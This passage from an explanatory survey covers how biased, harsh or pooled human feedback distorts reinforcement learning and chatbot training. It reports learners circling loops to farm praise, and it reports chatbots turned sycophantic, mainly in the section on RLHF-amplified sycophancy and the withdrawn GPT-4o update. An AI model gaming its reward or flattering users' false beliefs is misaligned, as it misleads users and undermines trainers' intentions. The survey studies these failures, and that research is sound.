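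They call such a loop a *positive circuit*. If the feedback around it averages 0.5 per step, staying in it is worth about 0.5/(1 - 0.99) = 50 points to a learner with γ = 0.99. The trainer would need to make reaching the goal worth more than that, and with γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

The car trainers had originally taught a learner with γ = 0, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 online workers therefore trained learners with various discount factors to find water in a small maze. Success again fell as γ rose. Thirty-five of the workers gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave more negative than positive feedback overall. Mostly negative feedback across a session therefore doesn't rule out circling, because a loop may pass only through the steps the trainer likes.

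Turning the maze into a continuing task largely solved the problem. Knox and Stone found similar success rates at every γ below 1, with the highest at 0.99. The far-sighted learners had also learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful learners with γ = 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with none of those with γ = 0 or 0.7.

### When trainers turn harsh

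Excess blame is much less well documented than excess praise. The clearest case comes from the same maze, where most workers who trained learners with a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more blame than praise. They seem to have become harsh because praise didn't work. One worker, whose learner had a γ of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment had an effect.

Constant negative feedback was useful in that maze because reaching the water was the only way to end an attempt, so a learner that lost points on every step had a reason to get there quickly. It would also encourage a learner to finish quickly in any other task where every ending is good. But if a bad ending is nearby, as in the pit example, it could teach the learner to head for that ending to avoid losing more points.

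Knox and Stone tested a version of the maze with a pit closer to the start than the water. They expected a trainer who gave only blame to produce a learner that kept jumping into the pit. Learners with γ = 0.99 did much better when the task continued after each ending than when the ending stopped the reward. This fits the offset argument, but it doesn't show that blame sent any learners into the pit. Among the 16 people whose learners faced endings that stopped the reward, those who gave relatively more blame tended to have more success, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Learners circling for praise may still have been a bigger problem than learners jumping into the pit because of blame.

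In the version with real endings, a learner that planned less thoroughly also did better than one that planned well. Knox and Stone suspect it did better because it was worse at finding the circuits. Improving a learner's ability to maximise feedback can therefore make its behaviour worse if the feedback has the wrong offset.

Trainers can also become harsher after seeing something better. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied these *contrast effects* in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, using six trials with 150 online workers each. The workers rated videos of programs playing Atari games from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). Each worker first watched a beginner, an expert or a moderately skilled player, and the researchers then compared how the three groups rated a moderately skilled player.

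In all three games, people rated the moderate player higher after watching a beginner and lower after watching an expert. When raters could see the game score, the drop after an expert was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), so an objective measure may help reduce this bias. The effect also wasn't significant when the player came from late in training, perhaps because it looked much like the expert.

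The comparison had a flaw, because the control ratings came from the first video people saw and the other ratings came from the second. But if people had simply become harsher in their second rating, they would have rated the player lower in both groups. Instead, the ratings moved in opposite directions.

Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers instead of using these ratings for training. The simulated trainers started with the game's own rewards and multiplied them by a number between 0 and 1 that shrank as the learner's best score rose. The number shrank linearly or exponentially, and did so at every new high score, every two million steps, or once, halfway through training. The table shows average scores near the end of training and leaves out the two-million-step trainers.

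| Game | No skew | Linear, once | Exponential, once | Linear, every high score | Exponential, every high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong** | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | -20.3 | -6.8 |
| **Breakout** | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| **Space Invaders** | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| **Beam Rider** | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

Ramesh and colleagues report that skewed feedback reduced performance by up to 98%, which matches the results in Breakout. But the learner did better than with no skew in 7 of the 24 skewed conditions, including all four games when a linear skew took effect once. Either mild shrinkage helps, or scores vary so much between runs that the smaller differences mean little.

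These simulations also provide little evidence about a constant offset. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, and in Breakout the simulated trainer never gave a negative reward, so the damage there must come from a signal that keeps changing or becomes too weak to learn from. Pong resembles excessive negative feedback more closely, because it has penalties as well as rewards, and the simulated trainer made the penalties larger as the learner improved. One of the Pong learners finished at -20.3, close to the lowest possible score of -21.

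### What a trainer means by blame

Everything so far assumes that the learner treats feedback as reward to maximise, but people rarely seem to mean it that way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. Trainers could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock (-1) to treats (+1).

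A dog could walk up the path, turn back through the garden and start again. Despite some scolding on the way, feedback from 36 of the 39 people added up to more praise than blame over this loop, with an average total of +1.20, so the dog could gain praise by repeating it. Most people thought the dog cared about praise, since 92% said it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback mainly to communicate whether an action was correct, and expect the learner to want to do the right thing rather than collect praise.

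About half of the trainers fitted that description well. A second group of similar size praised the dog for being on the path even when it walked away from the house. Only one person gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 still rewarded the loop, although their praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved.

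A comment can also depend on how the learner has been behaving. In the simulated-dog experiment from the first section, workers rated the same tolerable step on a scale from -50 to 50. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports an average rating of 9.8 when the dog had previously behaved badly, -18.3 when it had behaved tolerably, and -10.8 when it had behaved well.

The paper proposes that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action:

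advantage = expected total after this action - expected total under the learner's current policy

Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 0, 5 and 8. If the learner almost always takes the first, the second has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the learner has switched to the third, the second has an advantage of -3 and deserves blame, even though the trainer still wants the same thing.

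The advantage explains the difference in ratings between the bad dog and the good one, but not all of the negative feedback. A tolerable step from a dog that has always been tolerable has an advantage of about zero, yet it got the lowest average rating, -18.3. The difference between that and -10.8 was not statistically significant, but -18.3 is clearly below zero. Workers may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving, or they may have rated any step negatively if it wasn't the best one.

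If a trainer praises actions by how much better they are than the learner's usual behavior (their advantage), the praise fades as the learner improves and good actions become usual. This can mislead an algorithm that treats praise as a fixed reward. In one demonstration, a trainer taught a small robot running TAMER to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession. When she later praised it only once for staying, the robot moved forward. The single reward had lowered its estimate of how good staying was, as blame would have.

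The paper's own algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using feedback to change the policy directly, so any praise makes the last action more likely and any blame makes it less likely. COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which teaching strategies COACH could use, so the result doesn't show how well COACH would work for ordinary users.

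Ramesh and colleagues treat judging a player against recent performance as a distortion, whereas COACH uses a similar habit as information. Both can be right, because the comparison helps if it is with the learner's own recent behaviour but misleads if the trainer has just watched a different, more skilful player.

### What silence means

If a learner treats feedback as reward, an action that gets no feedback earns zero. That is a low reward when the trainer praises generously, but it is the highest available when she only criticises, so the learner then has an incentive to do whatever she doesn't comment on.

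Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. They asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase away rats, and classified each session by whether the trainer usually responded to correct actions, incorrect actions or both. Trainers usually responded to both in 93 sessions, and usually rewarded correct actions but ignored incorrect ones in 125. They usually punished incorrect actions but ignored correct ones in only 6 sessions, and rarely responded at all in 3.

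Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is common advice. In three later studies with paid online workers, trainers used both reward and punishment in 446 of 519 sessions and relied mainly on punishment in only 4. Replacing the dog with a robot made no clear difference.

Their model uses three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action she thinks is right with probability m, and stays silent about one she thinks is wrong with probability n. Then

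P(silence if the action is right) = (1 - ε)m + εn

P(silence if the action is wrong) = εm + (1 - ε)n

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the trainer rarely withholds praise (m = 0.1) but usually withholds blame (n = 0.9). Silence follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, which makes it fairly strong evidence of a wrong action. If her habits were reversed, silence would be equally strong evidence of a right one. If m and n are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

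The learner doesn't need to know these habits in advance. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the learner can check whether silence in those situations usually followed right or wrong actions. In a comparison involving 43 volunteers, a learner that inferred what silence meant in this way reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence.

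An earlier comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from treating feedback as evidence. A learner that did this but ignored silence got every situation right in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical rewards and averaged them.

The model corrects for a trainer who comments on mistakes more often than on successes, but not for one who condemns correct actions, because it assumes she is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect actions. The Advise rule makes the same assumption with its accuracy parameter C.

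Suppose a severe trainer approves of 60% of right actions and 5% of wrong ones. If an action gets five approvals and five disapprovals from her, they cancel out under Advise, and the learner remains undecided. But five approvals in ten is typical for a right action from this trainer and very rare for a wrong one. If her errors are independent, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 that the action is right. Her praise is much stronger evidence than her blame, but the learner needs some outside standard to discover this.

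### Learners that ignore a constant offset

A trainer who is equally harsh about every action doesn't change COACH's average update. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with equal probability, and a fair trainer gives +1 for the better one and -1 for the worse. A harsh trainer subtracts 3 from each score, giving -2 and -4. Both scores now discourage the action just taken, but the worse action is discouraged twice as much. On average, the learner still moves towards the better action by the same amount. Its individual steps are larger and sometimes go the wrong way, so it learns less smoothly.

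Preference comparisons remove the offset before learning starts, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. A rater who undervalues every answer by the same amount can still say which of two is better. The same is true if reading an excellent answer to another question has raised her standards for both. Harshness towards one kind of answer doesn't cancel, so a rater who marks down every short answer will still choose the longer one too often.

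Comparisons between clips of equal length also leave the offset c undetermined, because adding 1 point to every step, or subtracting 4, changes no prediction. In a task that can end early, a learner trained with the reward model might then circle forever or jump into the pit, depending on the offset. Comparing clips of different lengths helps, because c is then added more times in the longer clip.

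Chatbot training usually avoids this problem because the reward model gives each complete answer a single score. Adding a constant to that score changes it by the same amount for every possible answer, however long the answer is. The problem could return if engineers scored each step of a longer task and let the chatbot decide when to stop.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots let users mark a single answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These votes are easier to collect than comparisons, but they depend on each user's idea of what is good enough. A demanding user may give a thumbs down to an answer she would have chosen over any alternative.

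Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method for training directly on such votes. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and let z be roughly the average of r over the model's own answers. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for one vote is

thumbs up: U × (1 - 1/(1 + exp(-(r - z))))

thumbs down: D × (1 - 1/(1 + exp(-(z - r))))

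Training reduces the loss by raising approved answers above the average change and lowering disapproved ones below it. The engineer chooses the weights U and D for the two kinds of vote. At the start, r and z are both zero, so each vote's effect is proportional to its weight.

Suppose severe users judge 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. They approve of 20 good answers and 1 bad one, which makes 21 approvals and 79 disapprovals. The table shows the total push on each group at the start of training.

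| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Net push, equal weights | Net push, U = 3.8 and D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good answers** | 20 | 30 | -10 | about +45 |
| **Bad answers** | 1 | 49 | -48 | about -45 |

With equal weights, training discourages good answers as well as bad ones. Weighting approvals more heavily gives them the same total influence as disapprovals, so training encourages answers that did better than average. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend roughly this balance, or slightly more weight on approvals.

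The weights correct only for overall harshness. If users are fair about recipes but severe about medical advice, one pair of weights for the whole dataset will still leave good medical answers with too low a reward. An engineer could balance each topic separately, but then a topic where the chatbot does give worse answers would look no worse than the rest. She can't tell from the votes alone whether the users are too strict or the answers are bad.

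### Learning from mistakes alone

Negative feedback on an answer also doesn't specify what should replace it. Suppose a chatbot names the capital of Australia as Sydney 60% of the time, Melbourne 25%, Canberra 10% and somewhere else 5%. A thumbs down for Sydney reduces its share to 10%. If the other answers keep their relative shares, Melbourne rises to 56% and Canberra to only 23%. The feedback was correct, but the chatbot's most likely answer is still wrong. A thumbs up for Canberra would have shown which answer was right.

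More penalties can lead the chatbot to the correct answer if they fall on wrong ones. If the chatbot tries again and a penalty for Melbourne cuts that answer's probability to 10%, Canberra becomes the most likely answer at 46%. Further penalties for wrong cities will keep moving probability towards Canberra, the only answer that is never penalized.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with known answers, and in one condition penalised wrong solutions without rewarding right ones. The models got better at solving problems, both on a single attempt and with up to 256 attempts, and often matched or beat models trained with both rewards and penalties. Rewarding right solutions without penalising wrong ones improved success on a single attempt, but made the models less likely to find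 a solution in many attempts because their solutions became less varied.

Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty shifts probability towards other solutions the model was already fairly likely to produce. This helps when the model has some chance of producing a correct solution and the checker never penalises correct solutions. The model also has to keep making new attempts, so that the next wrong answer is penalised too.

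Thumbs-down votes from a harsh user can break the second condition. If she also rejects "Canberra" because the reply was too curt, the right answer loses probability along with the wrong ones, and the chatbot may move towards answers that nobody has judged. Even when every vote is correct, an old set of votes may be incomplete, with many complaints about Sydney and none about Melbourne, because the chatbot that users were rating mostly repeated its first mistake.

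## Pooling the judgements of many raters

One harsh or careless rater has less influence when her votes are a small part of a large pool. Pooling works well against mistakes that raters make independently, but not against those that most of them share.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five raters judge which of two answers is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

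10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The careless trainer reached the same figure by answering five times, but that assumed she forgot her earlier answers. Five different people can't repeat each other's answers from memory, so their errors are more likely to be independent.

Now suppose that a tenth of the items involve a common misconception, and each rater is right about those only 30% of the time.

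| Number of raters | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on the misconception | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| **5** | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| **11** | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| **25** | 98% | 2% | 89% |
| **101** | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises with the number of raters but can't pass 90%. An engineer who sees only the last column would think that every extra rater had helped, even though one rater is more accurate than twenty-five on the misconception.

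The vote split can't be used to tell misconception items from ordinary ones, because raters split about 70 to 30 on both. Unanimity doesn't distinguish them either. Five raters all agree on 17% of the items of each kind, but their unanimous verdicts are right 98.6% of the time on ordinary items and only 1.4% of the time on misconception items.

If raters were instead right 66% of the time on every item, which gives the same average, a large enough pool would almost always be right.

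Raters can also share errors to a lesser degree, for example because they read the same instructions or search the same websites. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n raters measure the average opinion about as precisely as

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

independent raters would. With ρ at 0.2, a hundred raters are worth 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than five.

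### Weighting raters by their reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater is wrong without knowing the right answers. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Take a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority's.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she agrees with the provisional answers.
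3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This is the expectation-maximisation technique that Yamagata and colleagues used with Advise. Their learner could check trainers against the game's points, but here raters can only be checked against each other.

Suppose a panel has two careful raters, who are right 90% of the time, and three careless ones, who are right 60% of the time. Over many items, the careful raters agree with the majority 85.6% of the time and the careless ones 68.1%. These first estimates are too close together, but they already change some results. If the two careful raters choose answer A and the three careless ones choose B, the odds in favour of A are

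(0.856/0.144)² / (0.681/0.319)³ = 3.6

That gives A a probability of 78%, even though B has more votes. As the estimates approach the true accuracies, the probability rises to 96%. Dropping the least consistent raters is a cruder way to shift influence, since it gives them a weight of zero and everyone else equal weight.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. This lets it give a severe rater's approvals more weight than her rejections, provided the other raters aren't equally severe.

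The method relies on most raters being better than chance, because its estimates start from the majority's answers. If most raters are usually wrong, it will give them more weight than the others, as Hosseini and colleagues' method did.

Pooling can give wrong answers even when the raters are generally good. Suppose ten raters are each right 90% of the time on most subjects. On one subject, which makes up a tenth of the items, eight of them hold a false belief and are right only 10% of the time. The other two are still right 90% of the time.

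| | Right on all items | Agrees with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the eight with the false belief** | 82% | 90% |
| **Each of the two who know better** | 90% | 82% |

The consensus on that subject almost always follows the eight mistaken raters, so the method estimates that they are more reliable than the other two. Reliability weighting then gives less weight to the two people who could have corrected the mistake.

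### Pooling trainers while the learner acts

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, applied a similar idea to learners with several trainers. Each trainer says whether an action is the best one, and the system gives each trainer a trust score:

trust = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

For each trainer, a is the evidence that she is reliable and b is the evidence that she isn't. A new trainer's estimated reliability is 0.5. The system has no access to the right answers, so it checks each trainer against the pooled verdict. If the pooled verdict gives a 90% probability that an action is good, a rises by 0.8 (the difference between 90% and 10%) for each trainer who approved, and b rises by 0.8 for each trainer who disapproved.

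When trust scores are uncertain, the system mostly adds them up like weighted votes. As evidence accumulates, it relies more on multiplying probabilities, as Dawid and Skene's method does. Multiplying is more accurate when the scores are good but makes worse mistakes when they are bad.

Guo and colleagues tested this by simulating 50 trainers and 1,000 questions with two possible answers. Each trainer answered about a tenth of the questions. They varied the trainers' average accuracy from 51% to 100%, and how much accuracy differed between trainers. The combined method was almost always more accurate than a simple majority, a weighted vote or the probability method alone, and 487 of 900 comparisons were statistically significant. The voting methods did slightly better when all trainers had the same accuracy and it was below 75%, because there were then no differences in accuracy for the trust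 scores to reflect.

In a second test, five simulated trainers guided a learner through a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. When the trainers' average accuracy was 70%, the learner came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with around 70% for a learner with one trainer. The system stored earlier verdicts and asked again mainly when the pool had been unsure. This took about a tenth as many questions as asking after every action and produced better policies for most of the range of trainer accuracy.

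Neither test included errors shared among trainers. Some simulated trainers were unreliable, but each had a fixed accuracy and made mistakes independently of the others. Guo and colleagues also assume that more than half of the trainers do better than guessing. If most trainers shared a false belief, the system would raise their trust scores, and it would rarely query them again because the pooled judgement would appear certain.

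### Reliability weighting for language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, adapts Dawid and Skene's approach to chatbot training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates which of two answers is better, or whether they tie. It drops the ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

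With four equally reliable raters, the published formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-one split a weight of 0.59. An even split would get 0.5, so the formula discounts disagreement fairly gently. When all four raters share a misconception, their mistaken judgement gets 0.88, the highest weight available.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets. In MultiPref, 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of answers, with four votes on each pair. The second dataset contained 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, each with several ratings. They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, and compared the results with those of the same methods trained on unweighted votes.

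The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, according to a language-model judge. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length. Each cell gives the result without RGPO and then with it.

| Data and method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiPref, DPO** | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
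| **MultiPref, SimPO** | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| **MultiPref, IPO** | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| **HelpSteer2, DPO** | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| **HelpSteer2, SimPO** | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| **HelpSteer2, IPO** | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

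RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, if AlpacaEval scores without the length correction are counted. The largest gains came where ordinary SimPO had failed badly on HelpSteer2. Even with RGPO, Llama scored 26.1% there, below the 36.9% it had scored before any of this training.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated labels. With DPO on MultiPref, the labels alone raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.4%, while the agreement weights alone lowered it to 42.5%. RGPO also classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a plain vote, so part of the gain may come from leaving out close comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed votes whose raters said they were unsure. It did worse than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of votes. A fairer test would have dropped as many close comparisons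 as RGPO did.

The reliability estimates for HelpSteer2 are also questionable because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used a rating's position in the list in place of the rater's identity, and acknowledge that this may add noise.

The experiments didn't test shared error either. RGPO estimates each rater's habits only in terms of whether she picks the first answer, the second or neither. This can reveal a rater who favours whichever answer comes first, but not one who favours long or confident answers. If most raters favoured such answers, RGPO would treat that bias as reliability. The benchmarks might also miss the resulting fault, because a judge with the same bias would reward it.

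### How a shared preference makes chatbots sycophantic

Many raters may share a preference for answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this preference affects training when a user's question contains a false belief. It assumes unlimited comparisons, so random errors average out. Any sycophancy that training adds must then come from what the raters prefer on average, and adding more raters like them wouldn't reduce it.

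The important comparisons are *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, the bias for one question is

B = average of log(P/(1 - P)) over its mixed pairs

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is positive. A small amount of training on that reward then makes the chatbot agree with the false belief more often. If the formula only roughly fits the choices, B must exceed a margin that depends on how bad the fit is.

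B can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. B is then about -0.1, so the reward model favours correction on average.

Heavier training can also reverse the result, because it favours the individual answers with the highest scores rather than the type of answer with the highest average. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correction scores 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 5, so agreement averages half a point. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 10, full training reduces agreement slightly, to 19.4%. If the strength is 1, agreement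 rises to 59%, nearly all of it from the charming answers.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from agreeing answers when the user's belief is false. In this example, with a penalty strength of 1, subtracting 1.76 points would return agreement to 20%. They prove that the smallest deduction that prevents an increase in sycophancy produces the chatbot closest to the result of ordinary training, among all chatbots no more sycophantic than the original. Engineers would need an outside standard for which beliefs are false and a way to detect when an answer endorses them. The paper doesn't test the correction in training.

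The experiments measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. The researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer, such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

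They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This isn't entirely circular, because the researchers had used a different model's answers to measure whether the reward model favoured agreement. A version of the chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the one before RLHF.

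These results support the link from reward to behaviour better than the link from raters to reward. The researchers didn't measure B in human votes, and the reward models could favour agreement for other reasons, such as poor knowledge of the facts.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will make models more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. If so, choosing different raters would reduce sycophancy more than hiring more of the same kind.

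### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are judging answers to their own prompts. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these votes to the training of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

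OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user votes can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

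OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The user trial measured thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users in general like agreement, both the training signal and the trial will favour a more agreeable model.

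OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. The case is therefore good evidence that user feedback failed to catch the problem, but weaker evidence of how much of the problem that feedback caused. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good.

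### One score for people who want different things

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on everyone's votes learns to leave the grants out. This saves most students a little time, but some low-income students may miss out on college because they don't hear about the grants.

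Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 10. Mentioning the grants then helps by 1.2 units on average, but students vote against it four to one. The votes would be the same if the poorer students gained only 2 units, which would make the average effect negative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters.

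They also prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score to a mixed group of raters ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often. Suppose 55% of raters like short answers best, then medium, then long. The other 45% like medium best, then long, then short.

| Answer | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average |
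|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 55% against medium | 55% against long | 55% |
| **Medium** | 45% against short | 100% against long | 72.5% |
| **Long** | 45% against short | 0% against medium | 22.5% |

Medium-length answers get the highest score, although most raters prefer short ones. This may be a sensible compromise, but an engineer who just fits a reward model unknowingly chooses whose wishes count.

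The paper's method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters were judging by different standards. The paper tests the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data did not identify which group each label came from.

They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious version in the last row ranks each answer by a score near the bottom of its range.

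| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard, helpfulness labels only** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Standard, harmlessness labels only** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Standard, both kinds** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Range of scores, both kinds** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Range of scores, cautious version** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores for each answer didn't make the model safer until the researchers used that range cautiously. Caution helped because half of the labels penalised harmful answers, which gave those answers a wide range of scores. If all raters had made the same mistake, the model would have had no disagreement to learn from.

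### Raters who misreport their preferences

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example above, the raters who like short answers could claim to prefer long answers to medium ones, while honestly judging every pair that includes a short answer. Medium answers would then win only 45% of their comparisons against each rival, and short answers would rank first.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how to remove this incentive. They call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her feelings about a feature of the answers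 that nobody, including her, really cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic result about voting that allows only two kinds of strategyproof rule. One always follows the same rater, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the other always chooses between the same two options, both of which may be useless. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this limit.

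The researchers' compromise uses medians. Suppose five raters' votes imply that they value detail at -1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the last rater exaggerates and her votes imply 30, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

The method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for every feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy whose worst-case result across the plausible medians is best. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater judges more comparisons. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible average.

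These guarantees require strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must be able to adjust every feature independently of the others. An answer's length and its level of detail, for example, are hard to adjust separately. Pooling more raters also increases one source of error in the guarantee, which grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one judges. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part of the error constant.

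Taking the median rating protects against a few raters who exaggerate, but if three of five raters sincerely overvalue a confident tone, the median will be too high for confident answers. A strategyproof method doesn't correct this error, because it encourages raters to report what they believe, which these raters already do.

### Recovering a correct minority

Pooling can sometimes find the right answer even when most raters are wrong, if each rater also predicts how the others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed this method in 2017. It chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the raters predicted.

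Suppose a hundred raters judge advice on nosebleeds. Eighty say to tilt the head back, and they expect 10% of people to say "lean forward". The other twenty know that leaning forward is right and that the myth is common, so they expect 15% of people to agree with them. The average prediction for "lean forward" is 11%, but its actual share is 20%. This makes it the surprisingly popular answer, so the method selects it even though eighty of the hundred raters chose the other.

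Perhaps 95% of people would say tilting back is right if it were, and perhaps 80% would say so if it were a myth. People who aren't certain which is true should predict a share between the two. An actual share of 80% is then lower than predicted, which suggests that tilting back is a myth.

This assumes that raters answer honestly, share a roughly accurate picture of how opinions would divide in each world, and make predictions that fit their own beliefs. Some of them must also know the right answer, because otherwise there would be no correct votes to exceed the prediction.

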